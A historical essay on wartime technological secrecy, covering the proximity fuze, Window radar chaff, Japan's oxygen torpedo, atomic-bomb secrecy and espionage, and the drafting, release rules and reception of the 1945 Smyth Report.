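The Combined Chiefs began to give way in June 1944, when Germany started launching V-1 flying bombs at London. They reluctantly let British and American gunners use the fuze, and the guns moved to the Channel coast, where duds would fall into the sea. In the first week of the attacks the defenders destroyed 24 percent of the flying bombs they engaged, and in the last month 79 percent. On the last day of heavy attacks only 4 of 104 got through, although fighters and barrage balloons stopped some of the others. The gunners' new positions and weeks of practice must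 also have contributed to the improvement.

Germany then turned the V-1 on Antwerp, a port the Allied armies needed for supplies, and the Combined Chiefs dropped the remaining restrictions. Invention & Technology dates the approval for land targets to October 1944. In late December, during the Battle of the Bulge, American artillery used the fuze against infantry. The shells burst above the ground and threw fragments into foxholes that had protected men from ordinary shellfire. General George Patton reported that one bombardment of a battalion crossing the Sauer river had killed 702 Germans. NavWeaps says Patton disobeyed an order by using the shells, but Howeth says the ban was lifted before the battle, which fits the October approval better.

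### What Germany made of captured fuzes

German troops did capture the fuze in the Ardennes. An American magazine article, *Shells hunt targets by radio*, describes how they overran a dump containing thousands of the shells, then lost it in a counterattack without realizing what they had. Other units collected fragments, but according to Invention & Technology, German experts couldn't piece them together. NavWeaps says the Germans also recovered some duds but failed to copy them before the war ended.

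Germany had been working on a proximity fuze since before the war but never produced one that worked. It lacked the skill to make rugged miniature radio valves by the million, and even in the United States only one company, Sylvania, managed to make them both well and in large numbers. A captured fuze would have shown German engineers what to build, but they would still have lacked the factories to build it.

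In February 1945 American intelligence thought that Germany would need at least six months to start producing the proximity fuze if it had learned the fuze's secrets. Germany surrendered in May, so the Allies were risking very little by the time of the Ardennes battle in December 1944. An earlier release would have been more dangerous. If the Germans had captured good specimens in Normandy in June 1944, they could have had the fuze by winter, when there were still thousands of Allied bombers to shoot at. They might have been even quicker, because bombing had not yet damaged so much of their industry. Keeping the fuze off the European battlefield until the autumn of 1944 seems right, and the ban may have lasted only slightly longer than necessary.

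### Window: both sides had it and neither used it

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil or metallized paper that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A strip reflects radio waves best when its length is about half the wavelength. The German Würzburg radar, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, used a wavelength of 53.6 centimeters, so a strip about 27 centimeters long would reflect its signal well. A cloud of these strips produced so many echoes that the operator could not pick out the real aircraft.

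Unlike the fuze, Window was easy to copy. Anyone who found a strip could measure it and cut more, and Britain depended on radar as heavily as Germany did. Churchill recalls in *The Hinge of Fate* that Frederick Lindemann, his scientific adviser, had suggested the idea in 1937. The British Chiefs of Staff agreed to use it in April 1942, but withdrew their permission after Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, pointed out that the strips would also blind the radar in British night fighters.

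By then airmen were gossiping about Window, and the *Daily Mirror* had printed a cartoon inspired by it. Officials decided to spread a cover story that the trials had been a complete failure. In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that the Germans certainly understood the principle. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought this was decisive and wanted to start using Window at once. But he was absent from the November meeting on the question, where the head of Fighter Command argued for waiting. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, later claimed that he had been certain in 1942 that it was time to use Window, but the deputy who represented him at the meeting did not press for it.

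The British were right about what the Germans knew. *Düppel considerations* discusses a wartime German timetable that lists a conference on the threat in January 1942 and an order for immediate countermeasures that October. Düppel was the German name for the strips. German officials tightly restricted any mention of the subject, for much the same reason as the British.

Germany had better grounds for holding back. It had a weak bomber force and a strong, radar-guided night defense, so it stood to lose more than it gained if both sides used the strips. Britain was in a similar position during the heavy German raids of 1940 and 1941, but not by 1943. By one estimate that June, Germany could sustain only 10 to 15 long-range bombers a night against England, while Bomber Command was sending out hundreds.

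Even after opinion shifted, Window was not ready. In April 1943 a conference found that factories were making too few strips and cutting them to the wrong size. An automatic dispenser was 18 months away. The Chiefs then postponed the first use again, until the Allies had landed in Sicily. In July Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defense, was still worried about German retaliation, but Churchill took personal responsibility for the decision to go ahead.

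### Hamburg and the German recovery

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. Each dropped a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute, according to TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*. Searchlights swept aimlessly, and British listeners heard controllers and fighter pilots losing track of the raid. Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft. At the average loss rate for its previous six heavy attacks on the city, it would have lost about 48.

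| Raid | Bombers lost, as a share of those sent |
|---|---|
| Last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window | 6.1% |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 4.0% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 6.3% |

The defenders began to adapt within three days. By the second Hamburg raid, controllers had stopped trying to guide each fighter to a particular bomber and were broadcasting a running commentary on the position of the whole stream. Pilots went there and searched by eye. Over the target they used a tactic called Wild Boar, attacking bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of the Canadian official history, quotes a radar operator whose crew shot down two bombers over Berlin this way as saying, "Radar had nothing to do with our success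 that night". Within six weeks Window was no longer keeping losses low, although the table doesn't measure German adaptation exactly, because Berlin was a longer and more dangerous flight than Hamburg and violent thunderstorms affected the raid of 2 August.

The technical remedy took longer. Engineers had suggested in January a way to help radar operators distinguish a fast-moving aircraft from drifting foil, but the device, called Würzlaus, was not ready for demonstration until 10 August. Germany had nine months' warning but no working defense in time for the first attack, and the restrictions on discussing the strips probably contributed to the delay.

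### What the delay over Window cost

Just before the decision in July, Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, estimated that using Window since the beginning of April might have saved 230 British bombers and their crews, while German use of the strips might have saved 16 German bombers. The Chiefs of Staff put the British figure at 286, a quarter of Bomber Command's front-line strength. Historians of the bombing campaign have criticized the delay, and these numbers make it look inexcusable.

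Both British estimates are probably too high, because they take a third of the bombers lost and assume Window would have gone on saving that share. Between the first Hamburg raid and mid-November, Bomber Command lost 4.1 percent of the aircraft it sent on major raids against Germany, compared with 4.7 percent in the previous campaign against the Ruhr. Losses might have risen without Window, because many of the later flights were longer. Still, if the Germans could recover in six weeks, introducing Window in April would have moved those six good weeks to the spring, and July would have been worse for the bombers. Window had some lasting value against radar-guided guns. The share of bombers that came home damaged fell from 11.5 to 6.6 percent, though partly because fewer raids went to the heavily defended Ruhr.

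Even a quarter of Portal's saving would have been 57 bombers, most of them with seven men aboard, against 16 for the Germans. Britain should probably have used Window by the end of 1942, once it knew that the Germans understood it and that their bomber force was shrinking. Waiting also gave German engineers time to prepare, so the surprise might have been gone before anyone used it. (This is a judgment about the air war alone. The Hamburg raids killed tens of thousands of people in the city.)

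As feared, the Germans imitated the tactic. By the end of February 1944, according to Ghost Bombers, the German bomber corps was reporting good results with its own strips in raids on London. The corps had too few aircraft for this to make much difference.

### Japan's hidden torpedo

Japan hid its Type 93 torpedo in peacetime and used it freely once war began. Most torpedoes burned their fuel in compressed air, which is about four-fifths nitrogen, a gas that doesn't help fuel burn. The Type 93 used oxygen instead, so it could carry much more energy in the same space. It could run about 24,000 yards at 48 knots or more, compared with 6,000 yards at 45 knots for the Mark 15, the standard American destroyer torpedo.

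The project had restarted because of a false report. Japanese engineers had given up on oxygen in 1918 after repeated explosions. In 1926 a Japanese officer visiting Britain overheard that the torpedoes for two new British battleships used oxygen. NavWeaps notes that the British were only enriching the air with it, but the rumor convinced the Japanese navy to try again, and by 1933 it had a torpedo that started on ordinary air and then switched to pure oxygen. The Tides of History (2019) dates the navy's official adoption to November 1935.

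The Americans received a true report about the torpedo and rejected it. In 1940 an informant of the US naval attaché in Tokyo learned of the weapon, reportedly from a Japanese sailor who boasted that it used pure oxygen (WW2DB). Naval intelligence passed the report on as coming from an "impeccable" source. Cox (2017) explains in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it did not believe the Japanese could be ahead and thought compressed oxygen too dangerous. The concern about danger was not foolish, given what had happened in Japan in 1918, but the bureau could have warned captains to allow for the possibility that the torpedo existed.

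Cox, who directs the US Navy's history office, counts seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships lost to the oxygen torpedo. U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009) blames the torpedo's unrecognized range for American tactical errors through nearly the whole campaign, and argues that this was avoidable. Captains could have responded without an oxygen torpedo of their own if they had known its range.

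Hiding the Type 93 torpedo until the war seems to have been the right choice for Japan. It gave up any deterrent value a peacetime display might have had, but it entered the war with a weapon that American officers did not know to avoid. The United States had also stopped work on a long-range torpedo in 1941 to concentrate on producing existing models, and resumed only around 1944, after learning about the Type 93 in detail.

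## Who was kept from knowing about the atomic bomb before 1945, and who found out?

Physicists tried to hide the science behind the atomic bomb before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, and he gave the British Admiralty his patent on the idea to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed to Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who later advised Churchill, that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. The historian Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), found that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about Szilard. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he had in mind at the time, and they suspected he wanted to make money from the patent.

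In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, which is called fission. If each fission released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the idea secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

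On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was likely to be studying the same question. The letter, preserved in their correspondence, was a weak appeal. Szilard said he was writing only to explain a cable that he might send in some weeks. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and sent their results to *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and his friend Edward Teller wanted to delay publication and outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal to wait.

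The full proposal went to Paris and Britain on 31 March. Under it, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who made a discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a group in Washington that was working on fission. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

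Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Those neutrons came from the fission fragments some seconds later and could not sustain a chain reaction. According to Weart, Joliot also refused because his team believed in open science, expected someone else to publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. Weart adds that, as far as the team knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle, but that an agreement would have to include every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

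Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Joliot and Fermi had a conflict of interest because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. This is fair, but Joliot's condition was also sensible, since German physicists were never going to join and could do the same experiments.

On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. The paper prompted a British physicist to warn his government and German scientists to write to theirs. Within about a week, German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

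Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but Americans carried on. In April 1940 an American admiral suggested to the physicist Leo Szilard that physicists could censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June *Physical Review* printed the discovery of neptunium, an element that decays into plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send fission papers to a committee of physicists. The committee would release the harmless papers and circulate the others privately, and the withheld papers would eventually be published with their original dates. Within weeks Breit had the whole American field under censorship. According to APS News (2024), the withheld papers appeared in 1946.

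### Did the withheld papers mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, which meant graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured graphite and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it.

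Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy removed one chance to correct the German error but did not cause it, and the error may have come from impure samples. Ord notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans apparently didn't notice. They might have paid more attention to Fermi, a Nobel laureate. The secrecy also left the British, who had dismissed graphite too, unaware of their mistake until the Americans told them.

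Szilard's other success concerned plutonium. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton showed him a paper predicting that neutrons would turn uranium-238, the common form of uranium, into a new element that could also undergo fission. Turner agreed to hold it back. Weart calls the paper a possible "essential clue for the Germans", but by Ord's dates they had worked out the idea themselves by July, so the delay gained little against Germany. The delay mattered much more with the Soviet Union, which learned of the plutonium route only through espionage in 1943. Soviet scientists then went back to the published neptunium paper, which they had missed for three years.

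### What Flerov noticed

Georgy Flerov was a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army. In 1942, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its research and build one.

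The censorship itself was public. Time magazine reported that American scientific publications had adopted it, and that *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. Flerov could infer from the missing papers that an effort existed, but not what method it used. Nor could he conclude that a bomb was feasible, because a government might well hide a project that later failed. Ord doubts that the United States had any realistic way to avoid giving this clue.

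Moscow already had better information than Flerov's letter provided. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, had sent the Soviets a summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was practical. Kremlin officials had assumed that nobody could build the weapon in the foreseeable future, and Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, credit such intelligence with changing their minds. Flerov was also not the first to suggest a military project. Maslov (1941) had done so before Germany invaded, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*.

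Flerov's letter may have helped by giving officials a scientist's opinion that agreed with the spies' reports. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work on the bomb. Even then the Soviet program had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

### Germany learned little, and so did Congress

About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, most without knowing its purpose. The secrecy was meant mainly to keep Germany from finding out. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on whether it had worked. He warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence that it didn't know about the American project, because its government might have received reports and not believed them. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, recalled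 that an official had asked him whether the Americans could already have an atomic bomb, and that he had answered that it was extremely unlikely but not impossible.

In a second article, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) attributes German ignorance of the bomb largely to bad spying. Germany had hardly any working intelligence network in the United States and missed several high-profile leaks, so American security officers deserve only part of the credit.

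The Roosevelt administration kept the bomb project secret from most of Congress. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project's budget before an appropriations committee. The early money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. Officials rebuffed members who asked questions, including Harry Truman, then a senator. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to raise the matter on the floor of the House but relented. The administration later told a few members about the project, expecting them to approve more money and keep the others quiet.

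Bush had guessed that the expanded project would cost $400 million. It ended up costing about $2 billion, and no committee had the chance to question the increase. By Ord's calculation, the total equaled about nine days of American war spending. That was small enough to hide in a wartime budget, but it would have been much more conspicuous in peacetime.

### What Fuchs and Hall gave the Soviet Union

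Soviet intelligence did far better than Germany's. By one Soviet estimate, it collected about 10,000 typewritten pages on the bomb. Most of the important sources were insiders who sympathized with communism, and until the end of the war they were helping an ally of their own governments. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money.

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee, joined the British bomb program in 1941 and moved in August 1944 to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Americans designed the weapon. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, volunteered his help to the Soviets that year. Both men gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which was much harder to invent than the uranium one. A uranium bomb can fire one piece of uranium-235 into another. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an impurity that starts the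 chain reaction too early, so a plutonium bomb built the same way would fizzle before the pieces came together. The Americans solved this by implosion, surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosive charges that squeezed it from every side at once.

Hall described the implosion bomb and methods of purifying plutonium in October 1944, and by October 1945 Moscow also had a very detailed account from Fuchs. Having two sources mattered because Soviet officials worried about planted information. The Soviets copied the American design for their first bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria telephoned a man who had seen American tests and demanded to know whether the Soviet explosion had looked like the American one.

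Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Ord cites Richard Rhodes, who has written histories of both the American and Soviet bombs, for the higher figure. Rhodes favors it mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of August 1945. But a program with fifty people and a couple of tons of uranium could not make full use of a head start of more than two years, so the lower figure is at least as plausible. The program was badly short of uranium, which no stolen document could replace. Igor Kurchatov, who led it, thought that uranium seized in Germany had brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951.

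### How long would the monopoly last?

American forecasts of how long another country would need to catch up varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, is usually credited with the longest, up to twenty years. In September 1944, Bush and James Conant, another scientist overseeing the project, wrote that a country with good scientific and technical resources could do it in three or four. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

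U.S. intelligence agencies overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In 1948 the official *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The National Security Archive records that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date in September 1949, three days before President Truman announced that the Soviets had already tested a bomb.

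The CIA misjudged the Soviet bomb project partly because of its estimating office, which *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes as isolated from nearly the whole defense and foreign policy establishment. The estimators also relied partly on geologists' advice. Britain and the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war, but low-grade ore was plentiful. The estimators also could not account for the information Fuchs and Hall had given the Soviets, because they did not know how much there was.

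American intelligence was also watching the wrong technology. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes a top-secret 1951 paper that tracked Soviet heavy water production, but the Soviets had made their plutonium in a graphite reactor. Soviet secrecy was sometimes lax. When a physicist got lost on his first visit to Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow, a child directed him to the place "over the fence where they're making the atomic bomb".

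### A race with one runner

Many of the scientists who built the bomb joined the project because they feared that Germany would build one first. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never moved from research to large-scale production. By late that year the United States had spent only about $15 million, less than one percent of the eventual cost, so it paid for nearly all of its bomb after Germany had stopped trying to build one.

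Critics argue that secrecy kept this race going. Germany hid its lack of progress, and few people on the Allied side could ask whether the danger was still real. Wellerstein argues that secrecy also hid a change in the bomb's purpose. It was first meant to deter Germany from using a bomb of its own, but officials came to assume, with little discussion, that they would use it, eventually on Japan. Fewer than a dozen people considered wartime policy on the bomb. Albert Einstein, who signed a 1939 letter urging Roosevelt to act, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

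Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) goes further and claims that Britain had the evidence by the summer of 1942. Norwegian heavy water was going to only two addresses in Germany, at least one of them academic, which suggested small experiments. This was a useful hint but could not rule out a separate effort to make a uranium-235 bomb, which needs no heavy water.

The usual reply is that the Allies had to act on what they knew. Preston (2017) writes that they had only fragments of intelligence and learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. Ord also thinks racing was reasonable. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb, so it could have afforded a large bomb program. In April 1942 its physicists got a test reactor to produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Ord concedes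 that signs of American work sped up the German program slightly.

This reply justifies starting the project better than it justifies the Allies' long ignorance of the German program. They went to great lengths to sabotage the Norwegian plant but did surprisingly little spying on the program. Their main effort to learn about it, the Alsos Mission, followed the advancing armies through Italy, then France and Germany. By the end of 1944 the United States had already built most of its plants, and better news about Germany would have come too late to save much of the money.

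Secrecy about Germany also cannot explain why the work continued in the last few months, since everyone on the project knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945. In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it the full surrender terms and a chance to accept them. The petition never reached him, and the signers could not take their case to Congress or the newspapers without revealing the bomb.

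## Why did the United States publish the Smyth Report, and what did it give away?

Less than a month after Szilard's petition, the US government published a book about how it had made the bomb. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project since 1941, wrote the book, which soon became known as the Smyth Report. It came out three days after the Nagasaki raid. Wellerstein (2017) knows of no other case in which a government released a concise history of a secret weapon within days of first using it.

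### Two arguments for the same book

Smyth raised the idea in the fall of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, and then with Conant. Groves formally asked him to write the report in April 1944. He worked on it part-time in a Princeton office with bars on the windows and an armed guard in the next room, without knowing whether anyone would publish it.

The scientists running the project wanted an informed public. They worried about the period between the first use of the bomb and the laws and treaties that would eventually govern it. Smyth (1945) argued in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that citizens were responsible for national policy and could not make it wisely if they knew nothing. He didn't expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else.

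Groves wanted the report for the sake of secrecy. After the war, many of the people who had worked on the project would go home and talk. The report would show them what they could discuss, and anyone who went further risked prosecution under the Espionage Act. At Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, Groves had tried to keep the local newspapers from learning anything, but reporters dug up a good deal by themselves. He found that they tended to be satisfied if he gave them even a little. He also wanted the report to name plenty of participants, because people who felt overlooked might reveal secrets while claiming credit.

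In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), Smyth found it interesting that both the people who wanted to release the most information and those who wanted to release the least had supported his report.

### The rules for what to release

Smyth agreed on a set of rules with Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, who edited and censored the manuscript with two assistants. The earliest written version that Wellerstein found dates from May 1945. Under these rules, a piece of information had to be useful in at least one of two ways:

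- I(A): readers needed it for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole.
- I(B): it was of real scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States.

It also had to be safe to release for at least one of four reasons:

- II(A): competent scientists generally knew it already.
- II(B): competent scientists could deduce or guess it from existing knowledge once they learned that the project had succeeded.
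- III(A): it had no real bearing on making atomic bombs.
- III(B): fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

Rule II(B) assumed that using the bomb would reveal that it was feasible, and that rivals would draw conclusions from this. On 31 July the officials were still changing the wording from what scientists "can" deduce to what they "will surely" deduce. Rule III(B) measured a secret by the work a rival would need to rediscover it. This was sensible for any single fact, but the rule did not account for the total, so twenty facts that each just passed could together save a rival 300 years of scientists' labor.

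Basic nuclear physics easily met the criteria for release. By 1940, scientists everywhere knew that neutrons could split uranium, that this released more neutrons, and that a chain reaction might therefore be explosive. These facts met I(A) because nobody could understand the project without them, and II(A) because they were already in print.

The metallurgy of plutonium did not qualify for release. It met I(B), because it would certainly have interested scientists, but it met none of the safety conditions. Outsiders did not know it and could hardly guess it, bomb makers needed it, and no college laboratory had the plutonium to study. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) quotes a letter of April 1945 in which Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that Groves wanted to leave out the metallurgy and much of the chemistry because the average scientist lacked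 the materials to do such work. This was a reason for secrecy because a rival without the materials could not easily get the results except by reading them. Smyth admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

The censors also removed the ordnance work, meaning the design of the bomb itself. Smyth could describe the general problem but not the solutions, and the censors cut implosion entirely. Only two paragraphs covered Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources. The chapter on gaseous diffusion explained that uranium gas passes through a porous barrier and that the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster. It did not explain how to make the barrier or reveal that the builders had coated the equipment with nickel to protect it from the corrosive gas.

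### Was the report misleading?

Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the Smyth Report "brilliantly misleading" because it concentrated on physics, when the harder problems were in chemistry, engineering and metallurgy. The physicist Frank von Hippel replied in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that the report was accurate and was meant to show where secrecy began.

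Von Hippel is right about the intention. Smyth warned in his preface that secrecy had affected both the details and the general emphasis, and he opened the Los Alamos chapter of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* by saying that security prevented discussion of much of the work. A foreign engineer who read these warnings would know that something was missing. But the public wrongly came to think of the bomb as the work of physicists, and angry chemists and metallurgists wrote to Smyth for years. In August 1944 the physics divisions had only about 20 percent of the staff at Los Alamos, compared with 22 percent in chemistry and 28 percent in engineering and ordnance.

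Secrecy was only one reason for this emphasis. Smyth was a physicist, physicists had started the project and mostly led it, and Wellerstein thinks people have underestimated how much the physicists' own interests shaped the book.

### The argument over release

The report needed British consent because the bomb was an Allied project. On 2 August 1945, Groves and Conant met with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and tried to reassure him that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, had not read the manuscript and could not see why the Americans wanted to publish it. When he did read it, he was alarmed. After Groves and Conant talked to him, he wrote that the report "may well be necessary to maintain security of the really essential facts", which was Groves's own argument. Chadwick may have been sincere,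 but Wellerstein says that the British gave in under pressure.

President Truman heard the arguments on 9 August. Bush recalled in his memoirs that Truman said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this" and approved the release. The War Department gave journalists the thousand copies it had locked in Groves's office, and allowed them to broadcast the contents from nine in the evening on 11 August and print them the next day. Officials thought the intended title, *Atomic Bombs*, was too revealing to print in advance, so they planned to add it later with a rubber stamp. In the rush they stamped few copies, and the long subtitle became the title. Princeton University Press published its own edition in September and eventually sold almost 127,000 copies.

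Szilard, who had pressed harder than anyone for secrecy in 1939, publicly attacked the report in September 1945, though according to Wellerstein he did so mainly to criticize Groves. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called its publication "a serious breach of security". Dwight Eisenhower, then president-elect, complained in 1952 that it had given away too much, including the exact locations of the production plants. The complaint about locations is weak because plants employing tens of thousands of people could not have stayed hidden for long once everyone knew what they made. Strauss had a better case, since other countries could learn from the report which methods of making bomb material had succeeded. Groves had thought this wasn't worth hiding because it was too easy to learn from the newspapers.

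Groves kept some of the most important details secret, but he soon had to start releasing more information. Scientists wanted more freedom to publish, and contractors wanted the army to release their wartime reports. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for releasing more. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a US Department of Energy history, Tolman's committee doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security for long. It sorted subjects into those to release at once, those whose release would serve the country's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret. Reviewers released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, but many outside scientists considered the release insignificant. The diffusion barrier is still largely secret, and the government did not release some of the chemistry for extracting plutonium until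 the 1960s. Releasing information in an orderly way was probably better for Groves than total silence followed by leaks.

Smyth thought his report had greatly benefited democracy. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the army, and he doubted that legislators could have debated it properly without the information in the report. The public discussion of international control of the bomb had also depended on that information.

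### Did Hiroshima reveal the main secret?

Smyth argued in 1962 that the bombing of Hiroshima had been "the great disclosure", because it showed that an atomic bomb could be made. After that, he thought, any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could eventually build one. Brodie had made much the same point, that the bomb's existence was its most important secret.

Ten leading German nuclear physicists captured by the Allies provide some evidence on this. From July 1945 the Allies held them at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The British government kept the recordings secret for nearly fifty years, according to The New York Review of Books. The physicists believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Shortly before dinner on 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, that the Allies had dropped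 an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at the table.

German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records the physicists' first reactions to news of the atomic bomb. Heisenberg said he did not believe a word of it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague, thought the weapon had nothing to do with uranium. Hahn said he had not expected a bomb for another twenty years.

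At nine o'clock they heard the official announcement and began working out how the Americans had done it. Paul Harteck, a chemist, suggested mass spectrographs, instruments that separate atoms of different weights by bending a beam of them with a magnet. If each produced one milligram of uranium-235 a day, 100,000 of them might be enough, making 100 grams a day. At a hundred dollars apiece, they would cost $10 million. Karl Wirtz, a physicist, proposed either diffusion or a process using light. The Americans had used both diffusion and electromagnetic separation, which works on the same principle as Harteck's machines but cost far more than $10 million.

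On 14 August, eight days after the raid, Heisenberg gave the others a lecture on the theory of the bomb. His report to the German army in the winter of 1939–40 had contained many equations for a reactor but no derivations for a bomb.

This is good evidence that knowing a thing works can quickly lead experts to the right answer, but these men had studied uranium for years and had learned more than the bare fact of success. They were already discussing a cost of £500 million and a workforce of 180,000, so they knew the Americans had used brute industrial force. They also read the newspapers the next morning, and further reports may have helped Heisenberg prepare his lecture. *Bomb Apologetics*, a *Physics Today* article on the recordings, finds that the physicists came up with a self-serving story to explain their failure. What they said about their motives therefore deserves little trust,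 but their technical guesses are more reliable because they had less to gain by distorting them.

The Germans already knew part of what made a bomb feasible. Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist, writes that Heisenberg had concluded during the war that a bomb was possible in principle, but that it would take many years and an enormous industrial effort. Heisenberg had not calculated a precise value for the critical mass, the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosion. He learned from Hiroshima that a country could build a bomb within a few years if it was willing to pay. Harteck said that evening that Germany could never have employed 56,000 workers on such a project.

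Soviet spies had reported long before Hiroshima that a bomb was practical, but the Soviet program was still tiny in 1943. Stalin made the bomb a top priority after the Americans had used one. Officials could doubt a spy's report but not the destruction of a city, so the demonstration probably mattered most to the politicians who controlled the money. The Farm Hall physicists disagreed about Soviet prospects. Heisenberg thought the Soviet Union had scientists who could build a bomb, while Wirtz and Weizsäcker expected it to take at least ten years, though it took only four.

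### The Russian edition and the missing sentence

The Soviet Union had typeset a Russian translation of the Smyth Report by mid-November 1945 and published it on 30 January 1946 through a publisher of railway books. About 30,000 copies went out, many of them to scientists and engineers in the bomb program, who consulted it when they ran into difficulties. The writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled reading a copy in a labor camp. He later lectured on it to a scientific society that prisoners had formed in a Moscow jail.

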